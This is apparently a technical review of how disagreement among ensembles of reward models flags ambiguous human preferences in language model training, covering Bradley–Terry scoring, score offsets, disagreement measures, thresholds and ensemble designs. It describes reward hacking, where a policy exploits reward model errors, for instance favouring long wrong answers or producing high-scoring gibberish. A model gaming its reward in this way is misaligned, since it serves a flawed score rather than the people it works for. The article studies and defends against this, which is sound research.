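# Reward model ensemble disagreement as a signal of ambiguous preferences in language model training

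## What preference data teach a reward model and what they leave open

A reward model is a neural network trained on human comparisons to give a response a numerical score. Developers use these scores to train the language models behind chat assistants. Because the comparisons are finite, many reward models can fit them about equally well but score new responses differently. Some developers therefore train several reward models for the same task, called an ensemble. They treat ensemble disagreement, the spread in the models' scores for the same responses, as a sign that the data do not determine which response people would prefer.

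### From pretraining to a score

A language model begins with pretraining, in which a network learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The resulting model is good at continuing text but poor at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produces "George W. Bush" and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through later training stages, gives Bush's name and dates in office and then stops.

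Those later stages are forms of fine-tuning, which means further training of the same network on a smaller and more specific dataset. Lambert lists three that developers now combine. Instruction fine-tuning shows the model example answers, preference fine-tuning pushes it toward answers that people like better, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards covers tasks where a program can check the answer. Reward models belong mainly to preference fine-tuning, where nobody can write such a program. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) gives the example of a summary, which should be truthful but must also leave things out, so judging it means deciding what matters most to the reader.

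A reward model learns from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label that records which response a person preferred. Comparing responses is easier than grading them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, observes that a rater who doesn't know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may still pick the better of two with confidence. Even so, Gleave and Irving calculate that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each take over four years of full-time work.

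To build the reward model, developers copy the pretrained network and replace its last layer, which predicts tokens, with a randomly initialized layer that outputs a single number. They then fine-tune the whole network on the preference pairs.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The link between scores and labels is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

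p(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The quantity inside σ is the margin, the first response's score minus the second's. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of 1 gives 0.73, and a margin of 3 gives 0.95. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable, which is the same as minimizing the loss

L(r) = −average of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

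where y⁺ is the response the person preferred, y⁻ the one they rejected, and the average runs over all pairs in the dataset. A pair that the model orders correctly with a margin of 2 adds 0.13 to the sum behind that average. An undecided pair adds 0.69, and a pair that the model gets wrong by 2 adds 2.13.

The loss depends only on differences between scores. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*, a Google study of reward model ensembles, adding any constant C(x) to the scores of all responses to a prompt x therefore leaves every probability unchanged. This is harmless for a single reward model, since the constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, but it complicates comparing raw scores across models.

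### Length or accuracy

Even after the constants are removed, a more serious gap remains, because preference data may not determine how much each feature of an answer adds to the reward. Suppose that every pair in a dataset has one long, accurate answer and one short, wrong answer, and that labelers choose the long, accurate one 95 times in 100. Suppose also that the reward gives an answer a points for being long and b points for being accurate. The margin on every pair is then a + b, and the loss is lowest when σ(a + b) = 0.95, which fixes only the sum, a + b ≈ 2.94.

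That is one equation with two unknowns. A reward for length alone satisfies it, and so does a reward for accuracy alone, or any division of the 2.94 between them. All of these have the same loss, about 0.20 per pair, and held-out pairs of the same type cannot separate them either. They come apart on a long, wrong answer:

| Reward | a (length) | b (accuracy) | Probability that the long, accurate answer beats the short, wrong one (in the data) | Probability that a long, wrong answer beats a short, accurate one (new) |
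|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 2.94 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Equal mix | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy only | 0 | 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Such a reward is underdetermined, meaning that models that fit the preference data equally well score new responses differently. Real reward models have billions of parameters instead of two, and real data are less tidy, but the same thing can happen whenever two qualities occur together in the preference pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a plausible example in which all the rejected responses are obviously bad. A reward model trained on these data may learn to prefer a certain format but learn nothing about subtle truthfulness.

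The example also separates two kinds of uncertainty that a single probability combines. Gleave and Irving define aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible randomness in the process that generates the data, and epistemic uncertainty as a lack of knowledge that more data could reduce. The 5 labels in 100 that went to the short, wrong answer reflect aleatoric uncertainty. Labelers slip or differ, and collecting more labels would only measure that rate more exactly. Uncertainty about how the 2.94 divides between length and accuracy is epistemic. A few dozen labels comparing long, wrong answers with short, accurate ones would resolve it, but ten thousand more pairs of the original kind would not, because the longer answer in those pairs is always the accurate one.

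A single reward model's score doesn't distinguish uncertainty about what labelers prefer from an even split among them. The equal mix gives 0.50 to a long, wrong answer against a short, accurate one. If labelers had split evenly over tone, it would also give 0.50 to a formal answer against a chatty one of the same length and accuracy. Asking people which answer they prefer would settle the first case but produce the same even split in the second. Comparing all three rewards separates the cases, because they give 0.95, 0.50 and 0.05 on the first pair but all give 0.50 on the second. This is the basic argument for training more than one reward model.

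Learning which preferences are ambiguous depends on labels that record how annotators split. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on aggregated preferences cannot distinguish pairs on which all annotators agreed from pairs on which they divided evenly. If a dataset records only the majority vote, a five-to-zero vote and a three-to-two vote produce the same label.

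### Why training a policy leads away from the data

The choice between length and accuracy matters mainly because developers use reward models to change a language model's responses, so the reward models may have to score responses unlike those in the preference pairs. The language model is called the policy, and developers apply a reward model to it in two main ways.

Best-of-n leaves the policy's weights alone. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the weights. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer raises the probability of the responses that scored well, over many rounds. The usual objective is to maximize

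average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the policy being trained and π₀ is the policy before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the first distribution over responses has moved from the second, and is zero when they are identical. The number λ sets the price of moving.

Selecting the best of 64 answers by the length-only reward returns the longest, whether or not it is accurate. The result can be a long, wrong answer, even though the training pairs contained none. RLHF strengthens this bias toward length, because each round makes long answers more likely and the next round starts from the updated model. Gaining reward by exploiting errors in the reward model is called reward hacking, or overoptimization. In early experiments that Gleave and Irving cite, RLHF produced gibberish with high reward, and the KL penalty was the standard remedy.

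The KL penalty helps only indirectly. As Eisenstein and colleagues point out, it does not correct the reward model's errors, and staying near the starting policy π₀ does not keep responses near the preference data if, as is usual, another model wrote the responses in those data. The penalty also restrains the policy where the reward is accurate. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, RLHF moved much further from π₀ than best-of-n, whose KL divergence from π₀ is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16 and 3.2 for n = 64.

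They also measured how much fitted reward models disagree. For each of three tasks and three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in random seeds, the numbers that fix arbitrary choices such as starting weights and the order of the data. The models were about equally accurate on held-out pairs. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest size averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models built on separately pretrained networks each chose the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Some of this disagreement is harmless, since several of the 16 may be about equally good. The effect of RLHF is harder to dismiss, because the models' rankings of the policy's outputs agreed less and less as training went on, particularly where λ was low.

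These models were small by present standards, with at most 3 billion parameters, but later work gives no reason to think the problem went away. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had a set of public reward models rank the same list of items and found that an item's rank often differed greatly between models. Those models presumably differed in data and architecture as well as seed, so this is weaker evidence of underdetermination than the Google experiment. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) takes it as established that high accuracy on familiar pairs does not guarantee a well-aligned policy.

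### Where the idea came from

The use of disagreement as a signal is older than language models. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed training several learners on the same examples, then asking a teacher about an input that half of them classify one way and half the other. In the paper's simplest case, the target is a hidden number between 0 and 1, and the teacher answers each guess with "higher" or "lower". The answers so far leave an interval of possible targets. This interval is a simple example of a version space, the set of all learner settings consistent with the examples. As the interval shrinks, more random guesses fall outside it and give no new information, so the error shrinks only as an inverse power of the number of questions. Questions chosen by a large committee drawn from the interval nearly halve it each time, so the error shrinks exponentially.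 The proof assumes that some setting of the learner reproduces the teacher exactly.

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to human values. They retell a parable, perhaps apocryphal, about an army network that seemed to distinguish Soviet from American tanks but had learned to distinguish sunny photographs from cloudy ones. They argue that a system should detect that its training set contains no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask how to label them. They call this problem inductive ambiguity identification. One candidate they discuss, "Knows What It Knows" learning, keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible and answers only when all of them agree. Otherwise it outputs a special symbol and a human supplies the label. The method has strong guarantees, but it requires one of the hypotheses to be correct, and efficient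 algorithms existed at the time only for simple classes of hypotheses.

It is impractical to list every neural network that could plausibly explain a dataset. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposes a substitute that takes relatively little compute: train the same network about five times on the same data from different random starting weights, and treat the results as a sample of the models consistent with the data. Ensembles trained on handwritten digits were more uncertain when shown letters, as they should be, though among the letters their members agreed most on "I", which looks like a 1.

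D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that training procedures are commonly underspecified, meaning that they can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. In computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the seed did not affect held-out performance but did change behavior on tests designed to probe particular weaknesses. They distinguish this from cases where the predictor that best fits the data relies on a misleading feature. For example, one classifier of skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they suspected. Any predictor that fit those images as well as possible would have had to use the ink, so retraining with a new seed would not have exposed the problem.

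### What developers do with disagreement

Gleave and Irving set out two uses for disagreement within a reward model ensemble. The first is to send people the comparisons on which members disagree, as Christiano and others did in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games, so that scarce labels go to comparisons they would help settle. In the example, that means buying labels for long, wrong answers. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) similarly directs questions in robotics to the features that a person's earlier teaching left open, but it finds them from statistical patterns in that teaching rather than from an ensemble. The second use needs no new labels. During best-of-n or RLHF, the developer lowers the reward of responses on which members disagree, so that the policy gains less from a long, wrong answer that only some members score highly.

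Both uses depend on the members making different errors. If every member in the example had learned to favor length, all would give the long, wrong answer a probability of 0.95, and there would be no disagreement to warn the labelers or to use in training the policy. Eisenstein and colleagues show a real case in which every member of the ensemble scored a wordy reply as good even though it did not answer the user.

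## Measuring disagreement between reward models

To decide whether a comparison is disputed, a developer scores the same responses with every reward model in the ensemble, removes the part of each score that carries no information about preference, and checks whether the spread of what remains exceeds a threshold. The removal step is easy to leave out, but without it, models that agree perfectly can appear to disagree.

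### Why raw scores mislead

Suppose five members score two responses, A and B, to the same prompt. A gets 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and B gets 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Every member scores A one point above B, so all five give the same probability, 0.73, that people prefer A. But the standard deviation of A's scores is about 3.2, which is large given that a margin of 3 between two responses corresponds to a probability of 0.95. (Variances and standard deviations in this section divide by one less than the number of members, the usual convention for samples.)

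These members differ only in the constant C(x), which does not affect the loss, so training does not push them toward the same value of C(x). Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that even infinitely many comparisons would not determine which of the equivalent reward models training returns. High variance across an ensemble may therefore reflect real uncertainty, or only different but equivalent solutions.

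The formula for the variance of a difference shows how the two get mixed. Across the members,

Var(r_A − r_B) = Var(r_A) + Var(r_B) − 2 Cov(r_A, r_B).

If each member adds its own constant to the scores of both responses, the constants affect every term on the right, but their effects cancel. In the example, the sum is 10 + 10 − 20 = 0, while Var(r_A) alone is 10.

Eisenstein and colleagues note that different offsets also make the median and minimum of the members' scores meaningless. In the example, the lowest score always comes from the first member, so a developer who takes the minimum as a cautious choice is using only that member.

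Error bars on each response's score have the same problem. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing uncertainty estimates, gives each response an interval of β standard deviations on either side of its mean score. It calculates the upper bound on the probability that people prefer A to B from the top of A's interval and the bottom of B's, and the lower bound from the opposite ends. With β = 1, the raw scores above produce bounds of 0.005 and 0.999, even though all five members give a probability of 0.73.

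### Removing the offset

Eisenstein and colleagues remove the offset during training. They add a penalty to the loss, so that each member minimizes

L(r) + η · average of (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²,

where η is a small positive number. To see why this works, write the two scores in a pair as c + m/2 and c − m/2, where m is the margin and c is the midpoint. Their sum is 2c, so the penalty is 4ηc². It pulls the midpoint toward zero and doesn't depend on the margin at all. The fifth member in the example, with scores of 9 and 8, has a squared sum of 289. Scores of 0.5 and −0.5 have the same margin and a squared sum of zero.

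*RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and warns that practitioners often overlook it, which can produce large but meaningless standard deviations. One reason to keep η small is that a strong penalty would blur real differences between pairs of responses to the same prompt. If one pair contains good responses and another contains bad ones, the penalty pulls both midpoints toward zero. The penalty also acts only on training pairs, so on a new prompt the members' midpoints should be closer together than without the penalty, but they may still differ.

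A developer can instead center each member's scores after training by subtracting that member's average over several responses to the same prompt. This is convenient with best-of-n, which already samples several responses. With only two responses, each centered score is plus or minus half the margin, so the spread across members is the same for both and cannot show which response the members disagree about. With sixteen, if a member scores one response eight points too high, its other centered scores are lowered by only half a point.

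For a comparison between two responses, the simplest remedy is to use margins, the differences between their scores, from the start. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats margins as meaningful measures of how strongly people prefer one response to another. Xu and colleagues go further and train a single model that reads both responses together and outputs the difference directly, so there is no separate score to carry an offset. They estimate uncertainty from how far a pair lies from the training data, without using an ensemble.

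### How much of the spread is offset

The correction can be large in practice. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) proposed a way to train policies using the variance across reward models. They first used ten reward models to score the responses in RewardBench, a public set of response pairs for testing reward models, on a scale from 1 to 20. For each pair, they computed the variance across the ten models of the accepted response's score and of the margin.

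| Category | Variance of the accepted response's score, median | Same, mean | Variance of the margin, median | Same, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 4.22 | 1.38 | 2.37 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.53 | 4.95 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 5.56 | 0.85 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 4.71 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

If the members' scores for the two responses varied independently and by similar amounts, the variance of the margin would be about double the variance of one score, or roughly 8 to 11. The measured mean variance of the margin ranges from 2.37 on Chat down to 0.09 on Reasoning, so most of the spread in raw scores cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Chat looks like the least disputed of the four categories by raw score variance but the most disputed by margin variance, so a developer who allocated a labeling budget by raw variance would have prioritized the wrong category.

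Part of the offset may come from how Banerjee and colleagues built the ensemble. They trained one reward model, then froze its network and trained ten output layers on top of it. Each output layer is a weighted sum of the same 2,048 features. The loss depends only on how the features of the two responses differ, so weights on features that both responses share get almost no training signal and may stay near their starting values. Those weights still add to every score. Ten separately trained networks could have a different balance of offset and real disagreement, so the figures are better evidence that offsets can dominate than of how much reward models in general disagree.

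The low figure for Reasoning can also be interpreted in more than one way. Banerjee and colleagues take it to mean that the members' preferences are much more consistent there. But two solutions to the same problem can share most of their text, so every member's margin may be close to zero, which keeps the variance low whether or not the members agree on the winner. Chat-Hard has lower margin variance than Chat, even though its pairs are meant to be harder to judge. This is easier to explain if margin variance partly tracks the size of the margins than if it simply tracks difficulty.

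### Four measures of disagreement

The standard deviation of centered scores measures disagreement about a single response and has the same units as the reward, so it is the natural choice for lowering the reward of a disputed response. The variance of the margins measures disagreement about a comparison between two responses, and it needs no centering because the offset cancels in each margin.

Both measures depend on the size of the margins as well as on whether the members agree. Suppose five members give margins of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The variance is 10, although every member gives A at least a 0.88 chance of winning. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found this pattern in a real ensemble of ten reward models trained on the same preference data in different random orders. The standard deviation of the margin was roughly stable for pairs with moderate margins and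 rose toward both extremes. It was 0.99 for one pair with a mean margin of 9.16, and 0.22 for another with a mean of 0.0027. Ranking pairs for labeling by standard deviation would put the first well ahead of the second, even though moving one standard deviation either way keeps the first pair's probability above 0.999 and moves the second's between about 0.45 and 0.56.

Part of the problem is that the data only loosely determine the size of a margin. As *ResponseRank* points out, most datasets record a single choice for each pair, so the training label is 0 or 1. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so the margin's final size depends on how the network generalizes across similar pairs and on practical choices such as when to end training, which can differ between members.

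Converting each margin m to a probability p = σ(m) before computing the variance removes most of this effect. For the margins from 2 to 10, the standard deviation of the probabilities is only 0.05. However, the conversion hides differences among large margins, which still matter in RLHF because the optimizer works with scores. It reinforces a response that scores 10 points above the alternative much more strongly than one that scores 2 points above.

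The fourth measure, mutual information, also starts from the probabilities. With p̄ for their average over the members,

I = H(p̄) − average of H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is. It is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and falls to 0 as the probability approaches 0 or 1. The first term is the entropy of the label when the members' predictions are averaged. The second is the entropy that remains, on average, once we know which member is correct. If one member is correct and all are equally plausible at first, the difference is the expected information one new label would give about which member that is.

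Mutual information and the variance of the probabilities usually rank comparisons in a similar order, but they can differ when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Two ensemble members that assign probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 have the same variance as two that assign 0.001 and 0.101, but the mutual information is about 0.007 bits for the first pair and 0.049 bits for the second. It is higher for the second pair because observing the unlikely label would nearly rule out the member that gave it a probability of 0.001, while neither label would do much to distinguish 0.45 from 0.55.

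### Four comparisons with five members

The example from the start of the section is case (a) below. In case (d), people in fact prefer B.

| Case | Members' margins for A over B | Mean probability that people prefer A | SD of centered scores | Variance of margins | SD of probabilities | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Offsets only | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
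| (b) Near tie | 0.1, 0.05, 0, −0.05, −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.0009 |
| (c) Dispute | 3, 3, 0, −3, −3 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| (d) Unanimous error | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean probability alone cannot distinguish the near tie from the dispute. Methods that treat a small margin between the two mean scores as a sign of uncertainty, which *RewardUQ* lists as a separate family, cannot distinguish them either. All four measures of spread separate the cases clearly.

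One label would change the members' weights much more in case (c) than in case (b). Suppose each member starts with a weight of 20% and a labeler chooses A. Each weight is then multiplied by the probability the member gave to that choice, and the weights are rescaled to sum to 100%. In case (c), this raises the combined weight of the two members with margins of 3 from 40% to 76% and lowers that of the two with margins of −3 from 40% to 4%. In case (b), the same label raises the weight of the member most favorable to A from 20% to 21%. Labelers may really be split in case (b), and all five members already predict that split.

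The variance of the label can be divided in the same way. A label coded as 0 or 1 with an even chance of each has a variance of 0.25. In case (c), 0.16 of this comes from differences between the members' probabilities, and 0.09 from the randomness in people's choices that those probabilities imply. (This calculation divides by five rather than four, so the standard deviation of the probabilities is 0.40 instead of 0.45.) In case (b), nearly all of the 0.25 comes from the implied randomness. *RewardUQ* identifies the first part with epistemic uncertainty and the second with aleatoric uncertainty. However, the division is accurate only if the members' probabilities are. Overconfident members will make an even split among labelers look like uncertainty that more labels could resolve.

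Case (d) gets zero on every measure, just like case (a), so a developer would have no reason to send it to a labeler.

### Setting a threshold

None of the measures has a natural cutoff. A margin variance of 2 may be common in one ensemble and rare in another, depending on how the members differ and how large their margins are. Developers can set a cutoff by computing the measure on pairs that no member has trained on and taking a quantile. If they use the 90th percentile, about one in ten pairs from similar data will exceed it. Training pairs are poorly suited to this because every member has already fitted the same labels on them, so they are likely to understate disagreement on new pairs.

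When money is the limit, a developer can set the threshold to fit the budget. With 100,000 candidate comparisons and funds for 5,000 labels, the developer ranks the candidates by disagreement and labels the top 5,000. Xu and colleagues face a similar trade-off when they send uncertain pairs to a slower language model that acts as a judge. They compare their rule with sending the same number of pairs at random, which is the right baseline for any budget because extra judgments should help to some extent whichever pairs are judged.

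*RewardUQ* instead counts a prediction as confident when the intervals around the two responses' mean scores do not overlap, so β replaces the threshold. This tests whether the order of the two responses is secure, which is a broader question than whether the members disagree. In cases (b) and (c) the two mean scores are equal after centering, so the intervals overlap for every β and the rule treats the near tie and the dispute alike. That may suit a developer who wants to avoid acting on weak preferences, but a developer buying labels to resolve disagreement would waste some of them on ties.

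A threshold can also look more precise than it is, because a variance estimated from only a few members is unreliable. If the margins follow a normal distribution, the standard error of a variance estimated from K members is √(2/(K − 1)) times the true variance, or 71% of it with five members, 47% with ten and 32% with twenty. Among pairs with the same true variance, some will exceed the threshold by chance.

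Banerjee and colleagues tested how the number of ensemble members affects policy updates in a simulation where the true rewards were known and the update gave less weight to rewards with higher variance. The updated policy was worse than the starting policy 0.8% of the time with exact variances, compared with 3.4% when the update ignored uncertainty. With estimated variances, the rate was 1.0% for twenty members, 2.3% for five and 5.2% for three, so estimates from three members did more harm than ignoring uncertainty. The simulation drew the reward errors from a normal distribution, and real reward models may need more or fewer members, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about interpreting the spread of three scores.

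### Why the threshold drifts

A disagreement threshold set at a quantile of held-out data can be relied on to flag the intended share of comparisons only while new comparisons resemble the held-out ones, and training the policy changes the responses. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agree less as RLHF proceeds, so a threshold set before training can later flag far more than its intended share. Xu and colleagues saw a similar shift without training a policy. Their model's uncertainty was consistently higher on two outside benchmarks than on its own training and validation data.

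Suppose the 90th percentile of the margins' standard deviation is 1.2 before RLHF, and that after several thousand steps half of the policy's new pairs exceed 1.2. A team that can label a tenth of the pairs would then receive five times as many as it can label. If the developer is instead lowering rewards for pairs above 1.2, a rule meant for exceptions would now change the reward for half the pairs.

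Recomputing the quantile on the policy's latest responses keeps the workload steady, but it hides changes in overall disagreement, because one pair in ten will exceed the new cutoff however uncertain the members have become. A developer can use the moving quantile to choose pairs for labeling and track the share of pairs above the original cutoff to detect those changes. However, that share can fall while the reward gets worse if the policy moves toward responses like the one in case (d), which every member scores too highly.

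## Choosing how the reward models differ, including by pretraining seed

Disagreement within an ensemble can reveal only errors that its members don't share. Developers choose which parts of training to repeat for each member and which to do once, and a mistake in a part done once can end up in every member. Repeating more of training makes the members more independent but usually requires more resources.

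A simple model shows how much independence matters. Suppose a member's margin on a comparison is off by s + u, where s is an error that all members share and u is an error that varies independently between members. Let v be the variance of the total error, and ρ the fraction of v that comes from s. With K members,

variance of the error in the average margin = v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

expected variance of the margins between members = v(1 − ρ).

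If the correlation ρ between members' errors is 0.8, averaging five members lowers the error variance to 84% of a single member's, and averaging a hundred lowers it only to about 80%. If ρ is 0.5, two members are enough to reach 75%. Disagreement also reflects less of the error when ρ is high. At 0.8, the variance between members is a fifth of a single member's error variance, and adding members only makes the estimate of that fifth more precise.

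### What can vary and what it costs

The table lists six ways to make members differ, roughly from the smallest change to the largest. A "pass" means running one response through the whole language model.

| What varies | What members still share | Cost of building | Cost of scoring a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small heads | The frozen network, preference data | Very low | One pass in total |
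| LoRA adapters | Starting weights, preference data | One light fine-tuning run per member | One pass per member |
| Sample of comparisons | The source of the comparisons and everything else held fixed | No extra cost | No extra cost |
| Fine-tuning seed | Starting weights, preference data | One full fine-tuning run per member | One pass per member |
| Pretraining seed | Architecture, source of the pretraining text, preference data | One pretraining run and one fine-tuning run per member | One pass per member |
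| Base model family | Preference data, any overlap in pretraining text | One full fine-tuning run per member | One pass per member |

Heads are small output networks on top of a single frozen language model. The language model converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers, the embedding, and each head turns the embedding into a score. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads with two layers of 128 units each. A penalty keeps each head's weights near their random starting values, which preserves differences between the heads. With an embedding of 2,048 numbers, one such head has about 280,000 weights, so all 20 add fewer than 6 million to a language model that may have billions. But every head receives the same embedding. If the language model gives a correct proof and a subtly flawed one nearly the same embedding, all the heads will tend to score them about equally, with little disagreement across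 the ensemble.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets ensemble members differ inside the network too. It freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small correction to each, the product of two thin matrices. A matrix with 2,048 rows and columns has about 4.2 million weights, while a correction of rank 16 has 65,536, or 1.6% as many. A developer can therefore store one base model and a small set of corrections, called an adapter, for each member. However, each adapter changes the computation throughout the network, so eight members need eight passes through it. Because of this computation, *RewardUQ* tested adapters only on models of up to 4 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for heads.

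Varying the data can be combined with any of the other methods. Gleave and Irving randomly gave each comparison a weight of 2 or 0 for each member, so every member trained on about half the dataset and any two members shared about a quarter of it. This requires no extra computation, but each member learns from fewer distinct comparisons. It also can't remove a correlation found throughout the dataset, such as the one between length and accuracy in the earlier example, because every random half contains it too.

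Developers build a finetune ensemble by training all the weights of the same pretrained model several times with different seeds. The seed sets the starting weights of the new output layer, the order of the comparisons and which parts of the network dropout randomly switches off during training. *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) reports that such ensembles tended to bring only marginal improvements with BERT, an early language model, and its variants. Fine-tuning usually left the weights close to their common starting point. Adding a lot of noise to the weights would have made the members differ more, but also made them less accurate.

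A pretrain ensemble takes no more compute to run than a finetune ensemble of the same size, but far more to build. Training a reward model on 77,000 comparisons for two epochs, with at most 1,024 tokens per response, processes at most about 315 million tokens. Pretraining a model on a trillion tokens processes over 3,000 times as many. The extra compute is easier to justify if the developer reuses the pretrained models, since one set can provide the starting points for reward models on many tasks.

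Starting from different families of publicly released base models, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, avoids the cost of pretraining. The members then differ in architecture, pretraining text and instruction tuning. One may also be more accurate than another, or give consistently larger margins, and either difference adds to the measured disagreement. A developer can at least correct for the difference in margin size by dividing each member's margins by their standard deviation on held-out pairs.

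### Averaging the weights

Scoring every response with several reward models takes a lot of compute during RLHF, so some developers merge the models. WARM, a 2024 method, averages the weights of several reward models to make one network. Fu and Xue explain in *UMM-RM* (2026) that this takes less compute than running the ensemble, but the merged network can remain vulnerable if the original models had similar biases. The merged network also gives only one score per response, so developers can't use it to measure disagreement.

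Averaging weights also restricts how the members can differ. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, rearranges its weights but leaves its outputs unchanged. Two separately pretrained networks may therefore do similar computations with differently arranged weights, and a network with the average of those weights may do neither computation well. Starting every member from the same pretrained model reduces this problem. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the weight-averaging work they cite covered only finetune ensembles.

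UMM-RM, Fu and Xue's own method, also ends with one network. It copies parts of a language model into eight "experts", trains them together on preference data and merges their weights. They tested it in RLHF with reward models built on the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, and used a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. UMM-RM generally earned higher rewards from the judge than WARM or an ensemble of four seeds when it used four or six of the specialized experts at a time. This is weak evidence about accurate reward models, though, because the single TinyLlama reward model picked the preferred answer in only 44.6% of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, which is worse than guessing.

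A developer who merges the ensemble's reward models for RLHF can keep the originals and run them on a sample of the policy's responses. A sample is enough for choosing which comparisons to label, but lowering the reward of each disputed response during training would require running the originals on every response.

### Comparing the cheaper methods

*RewardUQ* compares the head and LoRA ensembles with two methods that need only one trained model. One of them, Monte Carlo dropout, creates ensemble members during scoring by setting a different random selection of the embedding's numbers to zero for each member. *RewardUQ* uses 20 members. With Monte Carlo dropout, the reward is based on how much more probable a response is under the fine-tuned language model than under the original.

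The other method, a Bayesian linear head, has no members at all. It scores a response with a weighted sum of the numbers in its embedding z, and calculates its uncertainty from how the embeddings differed within the training pairs:

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = λI + the sum over training pairs of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ.

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant, separate from the λ that weights KL divergence in RLHF. The uncertainty is large in directions in which the training pairs rarely differed. Suppose the embedding has two features, length and accuracy, and that in each of 1,000 training pairs one answer is a unit higher on both. With λ = 1, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.03 for the difference between two such answers. If one answer is instead a unit higher on length but a unit lower on accuracy,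 the standard deviation is 1.41. The method can detect that the training data lacks such pairs without using an ensemble, but only if the embedding represents length and accuracy separately.

*RewardUQ* trained all four methods on each of three preference datasets, which range from about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, and tested them on RewardBench. Its ranking score combines accuracy (a) with the share of all predictions that are confident and correct (C_T) and the share that are confident and wrong (C_F).

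score = C_T / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − C_F / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

For example, a method scores 0.60 − 0.14 = 0.46 if it is right on 80% of pairs, and is confidently right on 50% of all pairs and confidently wrong on 5%.

The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings but trailed the ensemble of heads on the UltraFeedback dataset. With ordinary Qwen 3 models, the two methods that freeze the language model did worse than LoRA and dropout. They improved substantially when they started from Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of Qwen 3 models that Skywork had already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. This makes sense because a head can use only what the frozen embedding contains, and reward training makes the embedding more informative about preferences. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

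The ranking also reflects settings that *RewardUQ* chose for each method. The head ensemble had 20 members and the LoRA ensemble had 8. The confidence intervals extended two standard deviations on each side for the head ensemble, but only half a standard deviation for the Bayesian method. Starting from a model already tuned for rewards may have another drawback, which *RewardUQ* couldn't measure because it did not train any policies. Every member inherits any errors in Skywork's 26 million pairs, and RLHF may lead the policy toward responses where those errors matter more than they do on RewardBench.

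### Repeating pretraining

None of those ensembles repeats pretraining, but Eisenstein and colleagues did so in a study released in 2023 and published at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2024. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. T5 models learn by filling in missing spans of text. The seed set both a model's starting weights and its sample of C4, a large collection of web pages. No model completed a full pass through C4, so the five models at each size were trained on different text.

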